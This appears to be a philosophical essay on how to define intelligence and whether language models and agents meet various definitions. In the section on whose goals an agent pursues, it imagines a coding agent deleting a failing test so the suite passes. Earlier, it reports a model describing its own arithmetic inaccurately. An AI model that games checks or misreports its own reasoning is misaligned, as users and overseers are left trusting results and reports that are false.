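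Block had expected an objection of this kind, and replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. He also speculated that the machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, but Shieber points out that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

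So if the machine is conceivable but physically impossible, sensible conversation can still be excellent evidence of intelligence, even though intelligence does not consist in it. Similarly, if a perfect forgery of a Rembrandt took more paint than there is in the world, museums could treat any painting that looked exactly like a Rembrandt as genuine, but it would still be wrong to define a Rembrandt as anything that looks like one.

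Shieber builds this into a revised condition: a system is intelligent if it has a general capacity for sensible replies and doesn't need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition concerns the inside of the system, as Block said of a similar proposal, but Shieber argues that we can test for it from the outside. He compares the test to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three quarters of the darts land on red, probably at least half of the board is red, and we can be surer the more darts we throw. No table could hold replies to half of all possible questions. If a system answers three quarters of a random sample of questions sensibly, the chance that it could sensibly answer fewer than half of all possible questions is about 1 in 500 after 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 after 1,000.

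A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. By the same arithmetic, one of Block's tables that size could cover about 44 bits of conversation, or nine words. Language models can talk with someone for an hour, so they aren't using Block's method.

Language models might still use stored answers in places. Block suggested a hybrid machine that combined a small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. For example, "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block thought such a hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening during long tests. A language model can similarly answer one question by reciting a passage it has memorised and work out its answer to the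 next. To find out which it is doing in a particular case, we have to vary the question or examine the model's internal workings.

Excluding look-up tables leaves open which processes qualify as intelligent. Block described a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would have typed. It needs no giant table, but he suspected that it wasn't intelligent either, and admitted that he hadn't fully argued for this. He could say only that it lacks a certain "richness" that intelligent processing has. That is enough for his purpose, since we can reject a definition of life that covers paper clips without having a better one. But it is too vague to serve as a condition in a new definition, because two people could agree about everything a program computes and still disagree about whether its processing is rich enough.

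### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued for a much stronger condition. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, although he knows no Chinese. An English rule book tells him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, and he identifies them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. But Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese, even though he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

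Block's argument applies only to machines with very simple processing, whereas Searle's is meant to apply to every program, including one that simulates a brain in detail. If intelligence requires understanding in Searle's sense, no system can be intelligent solely because of the program it runs.

The strongest reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stored symbols. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

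Defenders of the reply say this doesn't settle the matter. If someone asks the man in Chinese about his childhood, the rules may produce a story about growing up in Shanghai, and if someone asks him in English, he will talk about Denver. The two sets of answers express different memories and opinions. Perhaps one brain is now supporting two minds, in which case we can't infer from the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese that the other mind doesn't understand it. Searle thought this absurd, but his argument doesn't show that it is false. The reply doesn't show that the system understands Chinese either. It shows only that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that nothing else does.

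Our reactions to thought experiments like this one depend heavily on what we are told to look at. Block reports an objection that the philosopher William Lycan made to a similar example of his. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block granted that this changes one's intuitions, but thought he could design an example that avoided the problem. He also disagreed with Searle's conclusion, so the two most famous defenders of a condition on inner processes disagree about which processes satisfy it. In Block's view, some systems in which a person shuffles symbols are intelligent, because intelligence depends on whether the causal relations among a system's states mirror those among ours.

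### Looking inside a language model

When Block and Searle wrote, no conversational program was complex enough for its inner workings to be a serious puzzle. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, now have many such programs to examine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model since overtaken by newer ones. They approximated parts of it with a network that is easier to interpret, whose units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable things such as a place or a rhyme.

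In one experiment, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and helped activate features that led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that was not in the question.

The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked how the model had got this result, its reply described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it produced an answer.

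These results bear directly on Block's condition, which concerns how a machine produces its answers. A machine that had only stored "Austin" as the reply to that question would have no Texas step for anyone to replace. The odd method of addition doesn't count against the model, because Block's Martians also do things differently from us. The evidence is limited because the researchers studied an approximation of the model and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but better tools can add to it.

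No discovery about what a program computes, including these results, could show that it meets Searle's condition, because he holds that no computation is sufficient for understanding. He allowed the rule book to be as complicated as anyone likes, so he could accept every finding about Texas features and still call the features more symbols that mean nothing to the system.

Johnston (2025), in *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, says looking inside these systems is worthwhile but "essentially null" without a clear concept of intelligence. This view is too pessimistic about Block's condition, since we don't need to agree on what intelligence is to find out whether a program looks up its answers or works them out. The view is fair for "understanding", which people use in at least two ways. If understanding Texas means having internal states that stand for Texas and using them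 to draw correct conclusions, then researchers can look for such states, and they have found some. If it means whatever Searle lacks in the room, nobody has said what researchers should look for.

We attribute understanding to other people and to animals without looking inside them. Searle said we do this with apes and dogs both because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. He thought a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he did not say what those powers are. So in practice his condition relies on biological similarity, and some writers make biology itself the condition.

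### Intelligence as a property of living things

Bruiger (2021) argues in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that a meaningful concept of intelligence refers to something "necessarily biological". In Bruiger's account, people first compared the intelligence of human beings, then extended the comparison to animals and now to machines, each time dropping more of what had given the concept its content. Bruiger thinks that if intelligence has nothing to do with humans in particular or with bodies shaped by natural selection, there may be no consistent basis for defining it.

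Bruiger instead defines intelligence as the ability to survive. An organism is autopoietic, meaning it continually produces and maintains itself. Because it can fail at this and die, things matter to it. It acts for its own purposes, while a program acts for those of its makers and users. Bruiger concludes that a tool has only intelligence derived from its makers and users, and that a machine would have intelligence of its own only if it were an artificial organism. Building one might require parts that can maintain and reorganise themselves, as living cells do.

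The historical part of this argument is weak, because a concept can apply beyond the cases it came from, provided that the extended version still supports predictions and explanations. The concept of temperature began with the feeling of hot and cold on human skin, but astronomers apply it to stars.

Defining intelligence as survival also defeats most of the concept's purpose. Bruiger accepts that all living things are then "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent", and that a reflex is no less intelligent than a plan if it serves the organism. A barnacle and a chimpanzee both qualify by being alive. To describe what the chimpanzee has that the barnacle lacks, we would need another concept, probably one much like the old concept of intelligence.

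The claim that a tool's intelligence belongs to its makers confuses the question of who found the solution with the question of whose purpose it serves. Programmers found every pun in Block's machine. Deep Blue's programmers, however, could not have found the moves that beat Kasparov, so those moves were not theirs in the same way. Still, Deep Blue had no stake in winning, and Bruiger has a good case that today's programs lack purposes of their own in this sense. We can accept that without denying that they solve problems.

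*Cognition and Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) defends a milder restriction. It defines cognition as the way living systems continually organise themselves and make sense of their surroundings, and intelligence as how competently that organisation solves problems under novelty, disturbance and uncertainty. On this account, artificial systems can have "engineered or derivative intelligence" and carry out functions that resemble cognition, but they aren't cognitive in the biological sense.

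This position avoids the trouble with the barnacle because it separates being alive from the ability to solve problems, which it treats as a matter of degree. It also allows comparisons of machines with one another and with organisms. But "derivative" could mean either that the solutions come from someone else or that the purposes do, and only the second is generally true of current systems.

Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) supplies the biological background in another article, *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, which presents cognition as a continuum across all living things. Bacteria exchange chemical signals and respond as a group, fungi adjust their growth to past and present supplies of nutrients, bees remember complicated routes between flowers, and octopuses use tools. None of this requires a human-like mind, and much of it doesn't require a brain. The account therefore greatly extends the concepts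 of cognition and intelligence for living things.

Dodig-Crnkovic limits the continuum to living systems, because non-living ones do not maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. Some non-living materials store information and respond differently to different stimuli, but Dodig-Crnkovic calls this "proto-cognition" rather than cognition proper. The restriction is fairly recent, since in an earlier article Dodig-Crnkovic (2022) wrote of developing "abiotic cognitive systems", such as robots.

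The line also depends on the single word "organism" in the definition. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* defines intelligence as the ability of an organism to learn, solve problems and adapt its behaviour to experience or to changes in its environment. If we replace "an organism" with "a system", many artificial systems satisfy the definition to some degree.

### Does the life condition explain anything?

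Restricting the concept to living things would be justified if being alive explained some difference in what systems can do. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* offers testable predictions. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small fragment, and experiments suggest that electrical signals between their cells help preserve the pattern of the missing parts. If cognition depends on the organisation of the whole organism, disrupting communication between cells should spoil this regrowth even when the machinery inside each cell still works, and experiments have found roughly that.

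Such results are a reason to take cognition in brainless tissue seriously. But they come from comparing intact organisms with disrupted ones, so they cannot show that a non-living system would lack the ability. To show that, someone would have to name a task that organisms can do because they are alive and predict that machines will fail at it.

Bruiger comes close to such a prediction in suggesting that an artificial system might need to be the product of some form of selection before it could have the autonomy and generality that people hope for. The claim about generality has become harder to defend, because programs that are not alive in any sense now converse, write software and prove theorems, all with the same underlying model. The claim about autonomy may well be true if autonomy means having purposes of one's own, but it is then close to true by definition.

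The philosopher Paul Dumouchel offers a more useful version of the idea in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019). He points out that people exist as individuals, each with one body in one place, and so have a personal interest in what they know. Someone who knows where a chair is wants to sit on it or avoid walking into it, while a program that locates the same chair has nothing to gain or lose. According to Dumouchel, this is why we can hold people responsible, punish them and argue with them as parties with a point of view, and why we can't do these things in the same way with an artificial system.

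That explains only accountability. A hospital has good reason to want a doctor who can be ashamed of a mistake or lose a licence, even if a program makes fewer mistakes. The hospital would need to consider this whether or not it called the program intelligent. Dumouchel does not claim that being alive is what matters, or that the difference is permanent, since it results from how people have chosen to build these systems.

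The life condition also leads to strange rankings of some imaginary machines. Suppose engineers build a robot that repairs its own parts, finds its own power and does little else. By Bruiger's standard, the robot would have an intelligence of its own, which a program that proves deep theorems would lack. Someone who mainly cares about autonomy might accept this, but it is very different from how people use the word "intelligence".

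### Moving the criteria

People who add conditions to the concept of intelligence are often accused of moving the goalposts. Once a machine meets a criterion for intelligence, critics replace that criterion with another. This pattern is known as the AI effect, and Tesler summed it up by saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The usual example is chess, which many people thought required intelligence to play well until Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

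Giving up chess as a criterion was reasonable. People had taken skill at chess as a sign of a wider ability to learn and plan, and Deep Blue showed that a machine could have the skill without that ability. Chess skill can still be a sign of wider ability in people. Those who changed their minds about chess had not necessarily changed their concept of intelligence. They had learned that one of their signs of it was unreliable for machines, much as the spectators learned that Jones's victories were unreliable evidence about Jones.

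The case is different when the only reason for a new criterion is that machines fail it. Imagine a critic who says that translation requires understanding, switches to poetry when programs translate well, and then to scientific discovery when they write good poems. If each ability was meant as a sign of something further, the critic should say what that is. If no performance would have been enough, then performance was never the criterion, and saying so at the start would have avoided a lot of testing.

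Defenders of machine intelligence revise their criteria too. After Block described his machine, some added that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block called this an ad hoc way of excluding a counterexample and predicted that further counterexamples would need further exclusions. Shieber replied that a ban on exponential storage is not ad hoc, because it makes precise what had bothered people about the machine, which is that it has memorised its answers. This is a good defence, and critics of artificial systems can use it too when their new condition makes explicit what had bothered them about the old test.

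These arguments also predate today's language models. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine with a stored response to every input in 1956, and the arguments of Searle and Block are more than forty years old. Someone who doubts for these reasons that a language model is intelligent is not inventing a condition because the model did well. The doubt would become suspect if the same person asked for evidence that the model works out its answers, received it, and then decided that working them out had never mattered.

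Critics can avoid this suspicion by saying in advance what would satisfy them. Block does so in part, since he would accept a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Bruiger would accept an artificial organism. Searle would accept a machine with the causal powers of a brain, but he gives engineers no way to tell whether they have built one.

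## Extending the concept by defining intelligence through behaviour

A requirement that intelligent systems understand is hard to test, and a requirement that they be alive excludes machines without showing what they cannot do. An alternative is to drop both requirements and judge a system only by its behaviour. This extends the concept, because a system no longer needs the right inner processes or a living body to count as intelligent. Turing's game was also a test of behaviour, but the behaviour had to resemble a person's, which an octopus could never achieve. Coelho Mollo sets five conditions for a shared concept, which rule out taking humans as the standard, and proposes a behavioural account that an octopus could satisfy.

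### Four features of behaviour

Psychologists, AI researchers and others have defined intelligence in many conflicting ways, but Coelho Mollo noticed that a large number of their definitions mention at least one of the same four features. He restates these as features of behaviour. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

- general: appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
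- flexible: it changes appropriately when circumstances are changed, new or uncertain;
- goal-directed: appropriate in light of goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive: it changes appropriately in light of the system's earlier interactions with the world.

Flexibility and adaptivity are easy to confuse. A driver who brakes for a fallen tree is being flexible, and one who takes a different road the next morning because of the tree is being adaptive.

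The words "often enough" exclude success by luck, such as a monkey opening a puzzle box once by accident. Coelho Mollo says that nobody can determine precisely how often is enough or when two circumstances count as different. But he says that a program that only recognises objects is not general in his sense, however many scenes it can handle, because it is still doing one kind of task.

### Symptoms rather than a definition

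Coelho Mollo doubts that most interesting scientific concepts have strict definitions, and he doesn't offer one for intelligence. He gives an operational account instead, which sets out what researchers should look for and how to test for it. He compares the four features to symptoms. A doctor can diagnose measles from a fever and a rash even though another illness sometimes causes the same rash.

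Symptoms can mislead in both directions. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, so they may show none of the four features. Coelho Mollo would then look at other evidence, such as whether they belong to a kind that typically behaves intelligently. Conversely, Block's look-up machine behaves intelligently but seems not to be intelligent. Coelho Mollo replies that such a machine is physically impossible, that intuitions about outlandish cases may not deserve much weight, and that we should expect an operational account to fail in contrived cases. The account only needs to work for real organisms and machines and for realistic future ones.

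This defence is fair, but it implies that Block is partly right. A rash can mislead a doctor only because there is more to measles than a rash. If judging the look-up machine by the four features gives the wrong answer, there must also be more to intelligence than those features. Coelho Mollo can accept this, since he only needs behaviour to be a good guide to intelligence in the cases researchers actually encounter.

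Once researchers have found a system that behaves intelligently, they can ask what makes it do so. Coelho Mollo suggests that very general and flexible behaviour may depend on internal representations that the system can store, reuse and recombine, much as speakers recombine words. Simpler, map-like representations may be enough for an animal that uses its intelligence mostly to find its way around. He thinks neural networks can have recombinable representations, so the explanation may apply to some machines as well as people.

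### Where to draw the line

Because behaviour can be more or less general and flexible, we have to decide how to classify systems that score very low. The liberal view would call nearly all of them slightly intelligent. Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold below which a system isn't intelligent at all, with intelligence coming in degrees above it. The threshold is vague, and he would place it wherever calling systems intelligent starts to be useful for research. Bacteria or plants would qualify if they turned out to behave in all four ways often enough.

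His main argument for the threshold is that calling bacteria slightly intelligent adds little to calling them cognitive. This does not carry over easily to machines, which may not be cognitive at all, but a similar argument does. If we know that a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, we can predict everything it will do, and calling it slightly intelligent adds nothing. Nobody could list all of a dog's responses. But if we know that a dog pursues its goals flexibly, we can predict that it will look for another way to its food when someone blocks the usual one, even if we have never seen it do so. The concept of intelligence helps most with systems whose responses are too varied to list, which is a reason for a threshold whatever cognition turns out to be.

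### Intelligence without cognition

Coelho Mollo places intelligence somewhere between cognition and rationality, but the overlap between the three is slightly untidy because people use different kinds of criteria for them. Coelho Mollo identifies cognition by the processes inside a system and intelligence by its behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists usually identify rationality by the process of reasoning, but economists and evolutionary biologists identify it by how close behaviour comes to an optimum, such as the greatest possible reward. An intelligent animal may fall well short of that optimum.

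Intelligence is defined here by behaviour and cognition by inner processes, so a system could be intelligent without being cognitive. If cognition requires self-maintenance, as some theorists think, this would be true of a machine that showed all four features without maintaining itself. If cognition is instead computation over representations, Coelho Mollo thinks all intelligent systems are probably cognitive, because the four features seem to require such computation.

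Some supporters of the computational view add that a system's representations must get their meaning from its own history and workings, not from its users' purposes. Coelho Mollo thinks that Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, plausibly fail this condition. The claim is more convincing for Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand, than for AlphaGo, which learned to judge positions from games. The features representing Texas found in one of Anthropic's language models also came from training, so language models may well meet the condition.

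If intelligence is possible without cognition, the two sides have one less reason to argue. Someone who believes that only living things are cognitive can still call a program intelligent and keep studying what is special about living things under the name of cognition.

### Testing a thermostat, AlphaGo and a language-model agent

An ordinary thermostat is goal-directed in a minimal sense, since its behaviour is appropriate if the goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees. It is barely flexible, because it responds to changes in temperature but will keep the heating on if someone leaves a window open in January. It isn't adaptive, because a year of cold mornings doesn't change its behaviour, and it isn't general, because it does only one thing. A "smart" thermostat that learns when a household gets up is slightly adaptive but no more general.

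AlphaGo does much better. It pursues the goal of winning, and it is very flexible within the game, since it can respond well to positions no one has seen before. It is adaptive in that training games shaped how it plays, although it did not learn during the match. But it can only play Go, so it isn't general. Coelho Mollo therefore counts it as rational within a narrow domain but not intelligent, while a supporter of the liberal view would call it intelligent to a low degree.

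A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or code editor, and take many steps to complete a task. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test case because its reported behaviour is general by any ordinary standard. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on whether the model should be called general intelligence, reports that it can work for days on tasks that combine several occupations and produce proofs that computers can check.

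Whether the agent behaves this way often enough depends on the success rate we demand. Huxiu reports that it can work independently for 12 hours if we accept success half the time, but only for 70 minutes if we require success 80 per cent of the time. Success half the time may be plenty for a mathematician who can check every proof, but it is not enough for a shopkeeper. The same article describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

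The best evidence of flexibility comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. An agent has to explore each one, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A system that only repeated solutions from its training data could not do this, so the agent is flexible on Coelho Mollo's account. The other two features, goal-directedness and adaptivity, are less straightforward.

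### Whose goals does the agent pursue?

We can't always tell what a system's goal is from a single action. Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, points out that pressing a light switch is intelligent if someone does it to light the room or to scare off a thief, but not if they lean on it by accident. He argues that to explain purposeful behaviour, we must also say how the agent represents its target. For example, Oedipus set out to marry the queen of Thebes, not his mother, although they were the same woman.

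Agents that write software raise the same problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests, and the agent deletes the test. Its behaviour is appropriate if its goal was that no test should fail, but inappropriate if its goal was that the program should work. To find out which goal it had, we could see what it does when it cannot edit the tests. This evidence is still behavioural, but we need it from many situations. Zipoli Caiani makes a similar point about identifying patterns in what agents do and would do, without claiming that the representations we ascribe to an agent must literally exist inside it.

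In either case, the user chose the agent's task. The definitions that Coelho Mollo draws on include forming goals as well as pursuing them, but he requires only that a system's behaviour suit goals it plausibly has. An employee who carries out a manager's plan pursues a goal that someone else set, and few people would say the work takes less intelligence for that reason. The agent also sets itself intermediate goals, such as finding the line of code that causes an error.

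In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one philosopher suggests a stricter standard. On this standard, an agent acts with skill, and not merely from habit, when it represents itself as doing one thing in order to achieve another. The philosopher sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not do this, and doesn't think we need to settle first whether the system is conscious.

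A behavioural account of intelligence includes goals because they help us explain and predict what a system does. A goal that guides a system's behaviour can do this whether it came from evolution, a manager or a user. The account therefore doesn't need Bruiger's requirement that a goal matter to the system that has it, which most artificial systems would fail however well they behaved.

### Can a model with fixed weights be adaptive?

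Training a language model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so if learning means changing them, the model stops learning when training ends.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show why this is too simple. They differed widely depending on how much of the model's earlier reasoning the software kept. An agent that can consult its notes on what happened ten moves ago changes its behaviour in light of earlier interactions, which is all that Coelho Mollo's account requires. He wants to allow for different mechanisms, so it would be odd for him to care whether the record is in the weights or in a text file.

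The agent adapts much less from one task to the next. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra invents its own notation for unfamiliar environments, more efficiently than the median human, but discards the notation afterwards and cannot build on it in later tasks. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. The comparison is helpful, although most people with the disorder had learned from their own experience for decades before it began.

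How much this weakness matters depends on how the four features are related. Coelho Mollo treats them as equally important, so an agent that is only somewhat adaptive could still qualify by being very general and flexible. But he notes that the philosopher Ellen Fridland considers adaptive learning crucial and explains the other three in terms of it. On her view, poor learning across tasks would be a more serious failing.

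The answer also depends on what we count as the system. Another respondent on Leiter Reports argues that there is no natural boundary between one version of GPT and the next, or between two people's conversations with the same version, and concludes that there may be no "it" to call intelligent. That conclusion goes too far, because we can choose a boundary and state it. A single conversation is adaptive while it lasts, but the weights alone are not adaptive after training. A model together with the company that keeps retraining it is adaptive over months, though the company's staff do much of the adapting.

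### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In a commentary published in *Nature* in early February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that artificial systems with general intelligence already exist. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and explain this as having enough breadth and depth. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them.

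The commentary sets no exact threshold for how much is enough. According to Daily Nous, the authors say any threshold would be arbitrary, but clear cases can still guide us, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. A system does not need to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass people, since no individual human meets all of those conditions.

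The authors sorted the evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty. A system reaches the lowest by holding an adequate conversation. Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle level includes achieving gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. The authors held that the best language models had reached the lower two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude later that year is at least a candidate for the highest level, though a mathematician guided the work.

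The commentary also answers several objections:

- Language models make things up. People also have false memories and cognitive biases.
- They have no bodies. We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.
- They don't act on their own initiative. Neither would an oracle that answered questions accurately but only when asked.
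- They have no model of the world. The authors say that having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- They need far more data than children do. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year.

### Does the commentary keep to one standard?

Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, noticed that the argument first defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then rejects that standard as biased towards humans when critics mention tasks that require a body. The argument can avoid this inconsistency by relying only on breadth and depth, with humans as one clear example. But then the list of human tasks can't also be used to show how demanding the standard is.

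Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, objects to the oracle reply. Conner suggests that general intelligence may require transferring knowledge between domains, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that language models may be unable to do this even in principle. The Hawking example does not answer this objection, because Hawking had a body and plenty of goals of his own. Conner is right that the oracle example assumes what it needs to prove, because someone who thinks general intelligence requires goals will deny that the oracle has it. But the claim that language models could never do these things looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has worked out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions.

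This standard is looser than Coelho Mollo's, which treats goal-directedness and adaptivity as features in their own right. An oracle that learned nothing from the questions people asked it could pass this test but do badly on his. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises the broader objection that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

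### Is behaviour the same evidence for machines as for people?

The paper points out that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and proposes doing the same for machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies on Daily Nous that we have background knowledge about people. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would have to look more closely after learning that someone had been stocking shops with imitation fruit. Similarly, when a person answers a hard question, we know that a human brain produced the answer, but we have no such knowledge about a machine.

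Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in one case than in another. But if some of the fruit may be imitation, the sensible response is to cut some open. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, as a look-up table would have to be. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

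In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we don't need intelligence to explain what language models do, because we already know the mechanism. Engineers optimised them statistically to predict the next token, or piece of text. We have no such explanation for human behaviour. On this view, to show that a machine was intelligent, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

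No machine could pass this test, because a program's mechanism accounts for whatever it does. The test would also cast doubt on human intelligence, because a complete theory of the brain would account for our behaviour in the same way. Knowing how engineers trained a model also does little to explain how it solves a particular problem. Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that we still lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

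Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers build language models to produce the signs we take as evidence of thought, so using those signs to evaluate the models is circular. This is a strong objection to tests where a judge decides whether text seems human or thoughtful. It has much less force when the result can be checked independently. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of computer-verified proofs.

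### Are benchmarks enough?

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, another reply that also appeared in shorter form in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the commentary of confusing success on benchmarks with general intelligence. A system trained on a benchmark, or on very similar material, may do badly in real situations that differ only slightly. They also argue that good behaviour can come from the wrong process. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

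The pigeon experiment is a better argument against narrow tests than against behavioural ones. To find out whether a pigeon can apply what it has learned to other situations, we would give it different tasks and watch what it did. Coelho Mollo's account already requires varied tasks, because a system that succeeds at only one kind of task isn't general.

The same applies to the most interesting evidence in the reply, a study in which researchers asked people and language models to judge how reliable various news sources were. People and models often gave the same final ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to remain confident. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a difference in the underlying process, hidden by the similar ratings. But the researchers found it by looking at behaviour, and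 responding appropriately to uncertainty is part of what Coelho Mollo means by flexibility. The models' misplaced confidence is also a better objection than the fact that they make mistakes, since a defender of the commentary can reply that people make mistakes too. As one commenter on Daily Nous observes, a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their own answers may be unreliable.

Part of the reply is already out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI solutions to open mathematical problems because, they argued, these mainly recombined existing techniques, and some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The second reason does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have tried to prove. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argued that language models lack persistent goals and rely on people to set their tasks.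 This is still true of most systems in ordinary use, but whether it counts against their intelligence depends on whether intelligence requires a system to choose its own goals or only to pursue them well.

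## Defining intelligence by a formula

Behavioural accounts of intelligence leave a lot to judgement, including how often a system must behave appropriately and how many kinds of task it must handle. A formula could replace these judgements with a calculation, so people who disagreed about a system could settle the matter by working out its score. Researchers have tried to build such a measure from the goals a system achieves, the skills it learns or the predictions it makes.

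### Goals achieved

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter look for what many existing definitions of intelligence have in common. Most describe an agent (anything that acts) succeeding in surroundings it doesn't fully know. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and then translate each part of this definition into mathematics.

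In their model, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. Almost any game, test or problem fits this pattern. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually detect this and change its guess.

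An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, whatever has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
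- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length has high complexity because the shortest way to describe it is usually to write it out.

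Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

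*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. The objection matters because the weights greatly affect an agent's score. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most 2^(−1000), however much people care about it, and describing a realistic hospital would take far more bits.

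Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A gets the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two, while agent B does the opposite.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 0.5, and B scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. By this measure A is more intelligent than B, although B succeeds in two environments and A in only one.

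### Which systems score well

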